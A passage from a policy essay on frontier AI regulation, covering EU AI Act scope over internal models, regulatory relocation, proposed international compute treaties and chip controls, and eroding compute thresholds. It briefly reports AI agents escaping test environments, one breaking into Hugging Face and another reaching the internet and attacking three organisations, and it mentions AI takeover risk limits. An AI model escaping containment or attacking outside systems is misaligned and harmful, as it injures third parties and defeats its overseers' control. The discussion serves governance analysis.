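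Suppose Tern trains a model in country B, outside the EU, and lets only its researchers there use it, to help design the next model. The words "own use in the Union" don't cover this. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies other ways the Act could apply. The Act covers organisations in the EU that use an AI system, so it could cover Tern's model if the company had a research office in Paris. It also applies when people in the EU use a system's output, which might include code that the model wrote for a product on sale there. But Tern could avoid the first provision by keeping its Paris staff from using the model, and a regulator would have to trace the code to apply the second.

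The duties are harder to avoid if Tern later sells the model in Europe, because they then cover the model's whole life, including development before the sale. If Tern keeps the model internal for six months first, it delays the Commission's access but must still have managed the risks. SB 53 goes further, since it requires summaries of the risks from internal use whether or not the model is ever sold.

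### Does the research exemption cover testing?

Article 2 contains two exemptions that could protect internal work. One covers models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. The other covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service, but not "testing in real world conditions". Pistillo interprets both fairly narrowly, arguing that once a company starts using a model internally, the Act applies unless scientific research is the model's only purpose.

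The Commission may soon have to defend its interpretation. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. It has publicly confirmed only that it sent them requests for information and is assessing the replies.

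Some lawyers say the Act does not apply to a model that a company is still testing. But in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could also be treated as failures to assess risk during internal research.

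Each side can find support in the exemption's wording. An agent that attacks a real company is plainly operating in real-world conditions. But the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, run to gather data, and an accidental escape hardly fits that description. The official's argument relies more on where the harm occurred, much as the territorial principle does.

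If the lawyers are right, a developer can train and test a model outside the EU under local rules, and the Act becomes relevant only when the developer prepares to sell the model in the EU. The Commission's interpretation would also let the Act apply to an unreleased model, but only after something has gone wrong. Neither interpretation would let the Commission inspect a foreign test before an accident if the developer had no plans to sell the model in Europe.

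The investigations also test whether the EU is willing to use its powers. Bloomberg notes that the investigations could increase tensions with the United States, because Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. Anton Leicht, a critic whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. In Bradford's terms, the EU has the market but may lack the political will.

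### Free models and companies that stay away

Some developers publish a model's parameters for anyone to download, which is usually called releasing "open weights". The AI Act exempts many of these models from part of its paperwork, but not those above the systemic-risk threshold.

Enforcing those duties is harder. A company that gives a model away may have little European revenue to lose. If it also has no European assets, the Commission would struggle to collect a fine. Withdrawing the model would not help much either, because users would already have copies.

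A developer can also refuse to license its model to people or companies based in the EU, as Meta did in 2024 with the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a European company that builds such a model into a product anyway becomes responsible as the model's provider. That company can test and document the model, but it can't make the original training run safer.

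A company that adapts a model usually avoids this responsibility. The Commission treats the company as a new provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, that means more than 10^26 FLOP of further training, which would be a frontier run in itself.

Companies can also give up the market. In the earlier example, Tern moved and gave up its customers at home when they were worth only $100 million to it. A fine based on worldwide turnover can strengthen the incentive to leave. A company with €20 billion in turnover and €200 million in European sales would risk a fine three times as large as those sales, so a cautious board might prefer to withdraw. Few leading developers would want to abandon a market as large as the EU, but a developer that sells mainly in China, or only to its own country's armed forces, would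 lose little. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### What a home government can claim

A developer's home government can regulate it even if it sells nothing, but that government's authority often overlaps with that of others. For example, Google runs a data centre in Hamina, Finland. Finland can regulate the site because it is on Finnish territory, the United States can give Google orders because it is an American company, and the EU can regulate any model trained there that Google sells in Europe.

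A government needs more than a legal claim to have control. Richardson and colleagues note that it also needs the power to enforce its orders and some cooperation from the company. If Finland and the United States gave Google contradictory orders, Google would probably weigh what each country could do to it. The United States would usually have the advantage because Google's headquarters, most of its senior staff and much of its computing are there.

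The US government's reach through American data centre operators is greater for AI projects than for data centres in general. Richardson and colleagues found that US companies operated 56%, by investment value, of the data centre projects outside the US that reportedly involved AI. Chinese companies operated almost none, although the data probably understate their share.

The US government has not used this power to impose safety duties on training abroad. On 20 November 2026, Trump instead threatened American technology companies with "a tremendous tax" if they built AI data centres in other countries. The Korea Times' *Trump vows 'tremendous tax' for US firms building data centers* (2026) reports that he gave no details and had not yet told his own officials. TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* links the threat to his concern that Chinese interests could gain control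 of American-owned infrastructure abroad.

The charge is so far only a threat, and Trump would struggle to impose it alone. IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026) notes that the US Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that Trump named no law that would authorise the charge. A tariff would not apply either, because a data centre in Finland is not an import. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2026 that the emergency-powers law he had used for earlier tariffs does not authorise tariffs.

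If Congress passed such a tax, leaving would cost companies more. Tern left because its home rule cost it $420 million, while moving to a country with no rule cost $300 million. A tax of $200 million per run would raise the cost of leaving to $500 million, so Tern would stay. An exit tax could therefore let a government adopt stricter safety rules without a common international minimum, although Trump has not proposed it for that purpose.

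Foreign developers would not pay such a tax. Other companies might avoid it by renting chips from a foreign owner instead of building their own sites, depending on how Congress wrote the law. The tax would also penalise companies that build abroad because they can't get power or permits at home, where local opposition now holds up new data centres.

### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries can't copy the American or the European approach, because they have neither a frontier developer nor a market that developers can't do without. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions with some influence over AI but no frontier developer of their own, including the EU, Japan, India and Brazil. According to their study, these jurisdictions have to govern models built elsewhere by companies they can't license or tax.

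As of 30 July 2026, only the EU and South Korea had binding, economy-wide laws that required model providers to assess serious risks. The same duties applied in France and Germany, which the study counts separately, through EU law. South Korea's law also covered conduct abroad that affected the Korean market or users in Korea. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

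Sixteen of the 20 governments had provisions in at least three of the four areas the study examined: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. The study's categories draw heavily on the EU's approach, which may make the EU's rules look more complete than the others, but this does not explain why so few of the other governments' provisions were binding.

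Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria have drafted bills that would require providers to assess risks, but none had passed when the study closed. If one of these bills became law, a developer that found the duties too costly could withdraw from that country and lose far less than it would by leaving the EU.

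## What common floors have been proposed?

A country too small to impose strict rules on a foreign developer by itself could impose them if the developer faced the same rules everywhere else worth moving to. Researchers have drafted several agreements of this kind since 2023, and the chief executive of Anthropic outlined another in 2026. No government has adopted any of them. Some would require tests for a handful of models, while others would ban training runs that a large cluster could finish in a day. The proposals also differ widely in how they treat outsiders, which largely determines whether a company such as Tern could still gain by leaving.

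### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or individual models. It would check whether each government's oversight of civilian AI met agreed minimum standards. Governments would still write their own laws, supervise their developers and punish offenders. Similarly, in civil aviation, a United Nations agency audits national regulators, and the regulators inspect the airlines.

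The proposal leaves the standards, including any compute threshold, to later negotiation, but it is more specific about trade with uncertified countries. Certified countries would ban imports from them of goods whose supply chain involved AI. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to them. Both bans could be conditions of certification, so a country that broke either would risk losing its certificate.

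The import ban could cover models that a company never sells. Suppose Tern moved to an uncertified country and used its model only internally, to design medicines. The EU's AI Act might not apply to the model, but certified countries would refuse the medicines. This would be hard to enforce, because a customs officer can't tell from a pill whether it was designed using AI.

Certifying governments also addresses a problem researchers found with the minimum tax, where the burden on companies depended partly on how strongly each country enforced its tax law. A government that copied the standards into law but did not enforce them should fail its review, provided the organisation was willing to fail an influential member.

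*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* combines certification with a stricter condition on chips. Its rules would start at 10^26 FLOP, and the threshold would rise over time so that they covered only a few models. Members would begin by requiring developers to notify the government of large runs, describe their security, report large data centres and foreign cloud jobs, and share the results of safety tests. Some governments had started to introduce these four duties by 2024.

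Each duty could become stricter as models improved. A duty to notify could become a duty to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and later a duty to get approval before training. Security rules could follow the five levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. In 2024 no developer had reached the third level, which is meant to stop criminal gangs. A duty to share test results could lead to a power to block a model's release.

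An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, would certify these national systems. It would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, and would start by evaluating models and try data centre inspections later. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would then bar uncertified countries from importing the most advanced chips. National regulators could apply the same condition to companies, so a developer that refused oversight could not get enough chips for a frontier run.

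Tern's move to a country without rules cost $300 million, assuming it could get chips there. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, Tern could use only chips that the country already had, made itself or smuggled in. Denying chips is more practical because so few companies make them. The nuclear goods covered by similar export controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three.

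The scheme depends on frontier training remaining large and visible. According to an estimate in the 2024 proposal, a training run in 2030 could use 2 × 10^29 FLOP and need tens of millions of H100s and 5 gigawatts of power. Withholding chips would work less well if developers learned to train such models with far less computing or to spread the work over many small sites.

The United States has no federal safety law for large training runs, so it might struggle to qualify today, but its developers depend on chips that a Taiwanese company makes.

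### Banning the largest runs

Two other proposals would cap training. One is a short draft treaty with two thresholds. Above a "danger threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to show that they had safeguards such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits. Above a "moratorium threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, members would have to prohibit civilian and military development of models and ban anyone from deploying, transferring, possessing or using them.

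These thresholds are very low by current standards. The cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier examples would pass the danger threshold in 25 seconds and the moratorium threshold in about seven hours. A single H100 at half its peak speed would pass the danger threshold in a little over three weeks, so the treaty would regulate many university projects that European and Californian law does not.

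The treaty counts only 32-bit operations. Developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. Members would need a rule for converting between formats, or a developer could argue that most of its training run did not count.

Each government would report its own large concentrations of chips. Members would promise to negotiate an inspection procedure and an international agency, but until then no outside body would check their reports. Members would send suspected violations to the UN Security Council. The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second country ratified it, and any member could leave with six months' notice. The treaty is explicitly a floor, since one article lets members regulate smaller runs or add their own requirements.

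Countries that stayed out would lose little, because the treaty contains no tariff or chip embargo. Their developers could not sell a model above the moratorium threshold to anyone in a member country, but they could train one, use it themselves and sell it elsewhere. The treaty would start with only two members, so almost every country would be outside it.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a cap at the same level with much stricter enforcement. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and they want governments to stop progress towards AI that is much more capable than people at every mental task until researchers know how to make it safe. Their agreement has three limits:

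- New training runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal.
- Further training of a model that existed before the agreement is illegal above 10^23 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval in advance.

Smaller runs need no approval. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, would have been illegal. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. The MIRI agreement lets people keep using these models, while the two-threshold treaty, read literally, would require their owners to delete them.

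To get approval, a developer has to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computing it will use. It may use only training techniques from an approved list. Inspectors from both the United States and China have to be present at the site and consent in writing. A French company that wanted to train a translation model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP would therefore need permission from both countries. A technical body could exempt work it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

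The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's executive council, and each could veto decisions by the technical body. Other countries could join the agreement without a council seat. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but many governments do not recognise it as a state, so Scher and colleagues suggest copying its arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

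The agreement also restricts research into better training methods, since these would let developers build more capable models without exceeding the compute limits. Scher and colleagues think the restriction is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Researchers moving abroad could matter more under this agreement than under a rule that covers only training. If some of them moved to a country outside the agreement, they might find more efficient methods using far fewer chips than a frontier run needs.

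The agreement controls relocation directly. Every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s must be in a facility that the government has declared to the technical body. Governments have 120 days to find these clusters and submit a register, which they then update at least every 90 days. An owner who wants to move chips must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Chips and chipmaking equipment normally can't go to non-members.

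Tern therefore could not ship its chips to a non-member country or buy new ones there. Companies in non-member countries could still rent chips inside a member country, but inspectors would monitor how they used them. Changing Tern's legal seat would make no difference, because the rule applies to the chips.

### Why 16 chips?

A limit of 16 chips seems extraordinarily strict when leading developers use 100,000. At half its peak speed, a cluster of 16 H100s performs

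16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 operations a second.

A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times California's threshold, would take such a cluster

5 × 10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^15) ≈ 6.3 × 10^10 seconds,

or nearly 2,000 years. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which would shorten the run to about 1,000 years. Either way, nobody could secretly train a model of that size on a cluster this small.

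But the MIRI agreement has to prevent much smaller runs. The table shows how long an undeclared cluster would take to reach each limit, running 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed.

| Chips | 10^22 FLOP, where approval starts | 10^24 FLOP, where the ban starts | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 1,000 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | 160 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 16 years |

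If owners had to register only clusters above 1,000 chips, a hidden cluster just below that limit could exceed the training cap in less than two weeks. Under a 16-chip limit, exceeding the cap would take two years, but a run large enough to need approval would still take only a week. The 16-chip limit is therefore much better at preventing training above the cap than at catching unapproved medium-sized runs.

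The limit on cluster size depends on the cap on training compute. If the agreement banned only runs above 10^26 FLOP, a cluster of 1,600 chips would take the same two years to reach the cap. Governments that agreed on a higher cap could therefore register far fewer clusters and leave small laboratories alone.

A lower limit also requires governments to find smaller clusters, which is harder. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to find. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. The limit might later have to fall to eight H100s.

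Someone might try to avoid the limit by linking small clusters. Fifty clusters of 16 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks if they lost no time exchanging data. The agreement would count them as one cluster because its definition includes chips in different places that work together on a job. But inspectors would first have to discover that the clusters were connected.

### Reserving computing for customers and safety research

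A compute-allocation minimum limits how much of a company's computing is available for training at all, whereas a cap limits the size of a single run. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the United States require leading developers to use at least 70% of their computing to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for training more capable models and similar work. The group, which forecasts AI progress, wrote the proposal for one country but thinks it could also work internationally.

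Suppose Tern has the same cluster of 100,000 chips. It would have to use 70,000 to answer customers' requests and 25,000 for published safety research. The remaining 5,000 could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so they would need almost five years for the run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP that all 100,000 could finish in three months.

However, a percentage limit rises as a company adds chips. If Tern could afford two million chips and find enough customers to keep 70% of them busy, its 5% would be 100,000 chips and it could do the original run on schedule. The AI Futures Project would have the government measure the capabilities of the companies' models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the percentages if progress was too fast.

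These duties would apply to frontier companies, with no compute threshold. The project wants strict limits in place by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which it defines as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI. Its researchers' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. The researchers suggest trying a safety minimum of 5–20% before then.

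The 70% minimum lets companies keep earning money while they slow down. It also covers models a company keeps for its own staff, which market-access rules can miss. Tern could not avoid the minimum by withholding a new model from sale, because work for its own staff would not count as serving customers.

Tern could still try to use its customers' share to help with training, for example by having a friendly customer produce training data with Tern's model and sell it back. The proposal would therefore stop companies from buying AI-generated data or training on data from their customers. Auditors with extensive access inside each company would check this, and protected whistleblowers could report violations.

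The 25% minimum is harder to enforce, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. The company knows far more about the work than the regulator does, and it has a reason to describe ordinary development as safety research. Requiring the company to publish the results avoids much of the dispute over what counts as safety research. If Tern used its safety share to find a better training method, it would pay for all the computing and its competitors would get the method free, so it would do better to spend that share on safety. Auditors would mainly have to check that Tern had published the results.

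But publication could make the research less useful. Tern might test an old or simplified model to avoid revealing how its best one works. The AI Futures Project would therefore start the minimum at about 5% and allow some approved omissions, such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask auditors for more omissions, but the auditors would have to ensure that any capability advances were still published. If the arrangement produced useful safety work without speeding up development too much, the minimum could rise to 25%.

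The project also describes an alternative in which auditors judge whether work is really about safety and estimate how much it helps the company improve its models. This would let companies keep more secrets, but it relies on auditors' judgement, which publication is meant to avoid.

Several things change if the rule is international:

- It can last longer. The project thinks the United States could slow down alone for about a year at most before China caught up, while an agreement could buy years or even decades.
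- Governments have to agree on auditors and give them more access. A state can tamper with its own data centres in ways that a company probably wouldn't, so the checks also need special hardware.
- Companies might have to publish all their AI research, not only the safety work. The United States would be reluctant to reveal its companies' methods alone, but has less to lose if China's companies do the same.
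- Unused capacity becomes more dangerous. Chips that had spent years serving customers could switch to training if the agreement collapsed, so the project's international plan includes a threat of "mutually assured compute destruction".

That international plan is called Plan A. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China would start it, and every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain would eventually join. Each government would regulate its own companies and the others would check the results, with no global regulator. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI-relevant computing is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that the checking equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre.

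An international version of the 5% limit on chips used for training and other capability work would also need a rule for companies with chips in several countries. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips in a member country and 50,000 in a country that hasn't joined. If the member counts only chips on its own territory, the company can serve its customers from there and train on all 50,000 chips abroad. If the member counts the company's chips worldwide, the limit is 7,500 chips. Counting worldwide would remove most of the benefit of building outside the agreement, but auditors would need access to the chips there.

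The project also suggests two alternatives to these minimums: a complete pause, in which companies could use their computing only to serve customers, or a rule that AI research may use only models at least nine months old. Its preferred long-term system would limit each company's estimated risk of causing an irreversible AI takeover, perhaps to 1% a month. Companies could then progress faster when they could show it was safe, but governments would have to agree on who estimated the risk.

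### Coordinating with China while keeping export controls

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes three steps to slow AI development without giving up America's lead. First, frontier developers would give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes this last step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

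The third step in Amodei's proposal is a series of possible agreements. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* lists four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the middle two as a requirement to test powerful models before release and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological risks and whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Amodei thinks a full pause is unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

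The speed limit would be hard to verify too. The New Indian Express objects that Amodei models it on the Cold War talks that limited nuclear missiles, which satellites could count. A data centre training a more capable successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but only if China let them into its companies and the United States trusted their reports. So far the two governments have taken a much smaller step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House announced in September 2026.

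Amodei would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China throughout. The Indian Express reports that he also wants stronger action against smuggling, theft of models and Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. He thinks a wider American lead over the next three to five years would give both countries more room to negotiate limits.

Under the Secure Chips Agreement, a country gets access to chips by accepting the rules. Amodei's chip controls, by contrast, would apparently remain even if China signed a safety agreement, so access to chips could not persuade it to sign. The controls would make large runs in China more expensive, but Chinese companies would still have a reason to train elsewhere, as they have done in Southeast Asia.

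Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the United States should first pause AI research and development, as soon as possible, to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. The United States would resume only if those talks failed and China seemed determined to race ahead. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the United States could slow down alone without losing its lead.

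### Where could a company still go?

The table compares the six proposals. The last column shows what happens if Tern moves to a country that has not joined.

| Proposal | Trigger | What members require | Who checks | What outsiders lose | Tern moves to a holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country certification | To be negotiated | Minimum standards of oversight | International AI Organization | Exports involving AI, possibly chips | Loses sales to members |
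| Secure Chips Agreement | 10^26 FLOP, rising | Notification, security and tests, later approval | National regulators and an international agency | Advanced chips | Can't import the chips it needs |
| Two-threshold treaty | 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP | Safeguards, then a ban | Members, until they create an agency | Sales to members of models above the cap | Can train for itself or other markets |
| MIRI agreement | 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, clusters above 16 H100s | Approval, then a ban, plus a chip register and research limits | US and Chinese inspectors and a technical body | Chips and chipmaking equipment | Can't take its chips or import new ones |
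| Compute-allocation minimums | Being a frontier company | For example, 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Auditors inside companies, with other governments checking | Not specified | Can train freely if members count only local chips |
| Amodei's third step | Depends on the agreement | From a bioweapons ban to a full pause | Unsettled for China | China lacks advanced chips whether or not it signs | Depends on whether the rules follow the company |

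A company gains little by moving between two members under any common floor that they enforce equally. Moving to a holdout is more attractive, especially if the floor is a cap. Suppose Tern expects to earn $2 billion from a run, including $1.2 billion from customers in member countries. If the two-threshold treaty bans the run, staying costs Tern the full $2 billion. Training in a holdout would cost $1.5 billion, because Tern would spend an extra $300 million and lose the customers in member countries, so it would leave. If members required only tests and refused to buy untested models, leaving would still cost $1.5 billion, but complying would cost $420 million, as it did under the home rule, so Tern would stay.

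The two-threshold treaty therefore gives companies a strong reason to move their largest runs and does little to stop them. If country certification relied only on the import ban, it would deter companies that sell mainly to member countries from moving, but not those that sell elsewhere. Compute-allocation minimums are also costly enough to make a non-member country attractive to companies, unless members count a company's chips worldwide or keep chips out of that country.

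The MIRI agreement and the Secure Chips Agreement come closest to removing the incentive to move, because Tern would struggle to get chips in a country that hadn't joined. They still depend on who joins, because either could fail without any company moving if developers already outside the agreement caught up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The AI Futures Project's estimate is longer because much of China's progress comes from American models and methods. If the United States and China stopped together without controlling anyone else, Scher and colleagues think the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

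China could also supply chips to other holdouts. It already produces some AI chips, and NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Huawei, Nvidia's largest Chinese competitor, has bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government. If China stayed outside a floor enforced by controlling access to chips, a company that was denied Nvidia's chips could look for a country that had bought Huawei's.

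## How high must the floor be, and does training compute still measure the right thing?

A common floor can fail even if every country adopts it. Members may set its duties too low to make AI safer, or tie them to a measure that developers can stay below without moving anything abroad. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak rule can leave a product less safe than no rule would, even though companies could carry on as before.

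### How a weak minimum can backfire

In one economic model, two companies work on the same product in turn. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model and chooses how much to invest in its safety and its performance. A downstream firm then adapts the model for a particular use, such as medical screening, and can improve both. The companies agree in advance how to share the revenue. Before either starts work, a regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both of them.

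The simplest version leaves out performance and assumes that customers pay for safety. Revenue equals the finished product's safety level, and each company pays the square of the amount of safety it adds, so adding 0.5 costs 0.25. Suppose the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's safety level reaches 0.5, and each company receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625.

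Now suppose the regulator requires the downstream firm, but not the developer, to reach 0.49. The product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, because the developer can now add nothing and leave the downstream firm to do all the work. Raising safety from 0 to 0.49 costs the downstream firm 0.240, and its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it still makes a tiny profit and goes ahead. The developer also earns 0.245, which is more than the 0.1875 it made before.

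| Minimum | Developer adds | Downstream firm adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the downstream firm only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the downstream firm only | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the downstream firm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

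The loss of safety in this example is small, but it can reach a quarter with an equal revenue split, because any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers the product's safety to that minimum. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by investing as before, so the rule changes nothing. Above 0.5, the rule makes the product safer. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, some weak minimum on the downstream firm will backfire unless one company takes all the revenue. The harmful range is wider when the developer gets a larger share.

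The last row shows the opposite effect. With a minimum on each company, safety doubles and both companies make more money than they did without regulation. A promise alone could not have achieved this. If the developer added 0.5 voluntarily, the downstream firm would do best by adding only 0.25. The developer's profit would then be 0.125, less than it makes with no agreement, so it would not take the risk. The two minimums let each company rely on the other. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

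Including performance doesn't remove the problem. In an example with one developer and three downstream firms, a minimum of 1.2 for the downstream firms alone made two of the three products less safe and reduced their combined safety. Adding a minimum of 0.8 for the developer prevented this.

### From companies to countries

Most members of a floor would not be in the position of these two companies. If Tern trains in country A and a rival trains in country B, they build separate models, and the rival has no duty to repair Tern's. A weak rule in B may fail to keep Tern in A, since B's rule in the earlier example had to cost Tern at least $120 million to do that. But a weak rule in B does not let Tern pass its safety work to another company.

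The result applies more directly when a supply chain crosses a border. If B regulates only finished AI products and a company there builds one on Tern's model, Tern can leave more of the safety work to that company. EU law already shifts duties this way when a developer excludes Europe and a company there uses its model anyway. In the economic model, the downstream firm can always pay to add the missing safety, but a real downstream firm can't add security during training. Countries that host developers therefore need to accept duties on training, even if other members already regulate products.

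Governments could also rely on each other in this way. Members might agree to accept one another's test results so that developers don't have to repeat tests in every country. A government with a good testing institute could then cut the institute's budget and leave the work to other members, as the developer did. Research on minimum taxes suggests the opposite effect, because a strict country that loses fewer companies can become stricter. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether governments see foreign tests as a substitute for their own. A floor could limit the risk by requiring each member to keep its own testing capacity.

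Companies in the model can rely on each other because a regulator imposes strict penalties. Governments have no regulator above them, so a written floor alone would not give them the same assurance.

Negotiators can't use the model to decide how many weeks of testing to require, because its safety levels have no real units. Its results do suggest that they should be wary of a minimum slightly below what leading developers already do. Such a minimum is easy to agree on because those developers would have to change almost nothing, but they could also see from it how much they could stop doing. The floor can be fairly low if it is meant only to stop companies moving, but it has to exceed current practice if it is meant to make AI models safer.

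### Falling below a threshold without moving

A strict duty achieves little if few models are large enough to trigger it. California and New York both set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP of training compute. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than that to train. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

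Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which let a developer train an equally capable model with less computing. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability needs C FLOP today, it will need

C ÷ 6^t

after t years. The table applies this to a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP when governments set the threshold. It assumes a 90-day run on the same chips as before, at 40% of their peak speed, and Heim and Koessler's rental price of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP.

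| Years after governments set the threshold | Training compute needed | Chips needed | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | $70 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 5,400 | $12 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 900 | $1.9 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 150 | $0.3 million |

Training the same model as Tern's 3 × 10^26 FLOP run would take 5 × 10^25 FLOP after one year, which is below California's threshold, and about 8 × 10^24 after two years, which is below the EU's as well. Tern could then avoid a testing duty that cost it $420 million without paying anything to move. An international floor with a fixed threshold would not stop this, because it only removes the advantage of going abroad.

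Verification becomes harder too. Scher and colleagues, who proposed the 16-chip registration limit, were unsure whether governments could find clusters of 1,000 chips. By the table's second year, a hidden cluster of that size could match what had been a frontier run.

These figures describe a trend, and a particular developer may do better or worse. Leading companies keep many of their methods secret, so a newcomer can't expect to match their efficiency straight away. Kaplan also didn't say that every Claude model was below 10^26. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), backslashN worries about plans like the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which would publish new training methods on the assumption that governments could monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. Vladimir Nesov replies that Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10^26. He guesses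 that one of them took 3 × 10^26 and that newer methods would reduce this about threefold, so a copy would still need a large cluster. If he is right, monitoring compute still works for the most capable models, but for a shorter time than treaty designers assumed.

The pace may also be increasing. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and thought much of the gain came from using AI to do the research. The estimate covers well-specified tasks and may not hold for messier work. If efficiency gains also doubled their pace, they would reach 36-fold a year, and the table's two-year figures would be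 reached after one year.

### Lowering the threshold on a schedule

The most direct remedy is a lower threshold. Anthropic has proposed 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects this to bring more of Anthropic's models under the rules than of most competitors', because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. He also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. But a tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of sixfold annual efficiency gains, so governments would soon need to lower the threshold again.

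Repeated cuts are hard to get through an international agreement. Suppose 20 members vote once a year on a lower threshold, each has a 95% chance of agreeing, and their decisions are independent. If the treaty requires unanimity, the chance of success in any year is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36.

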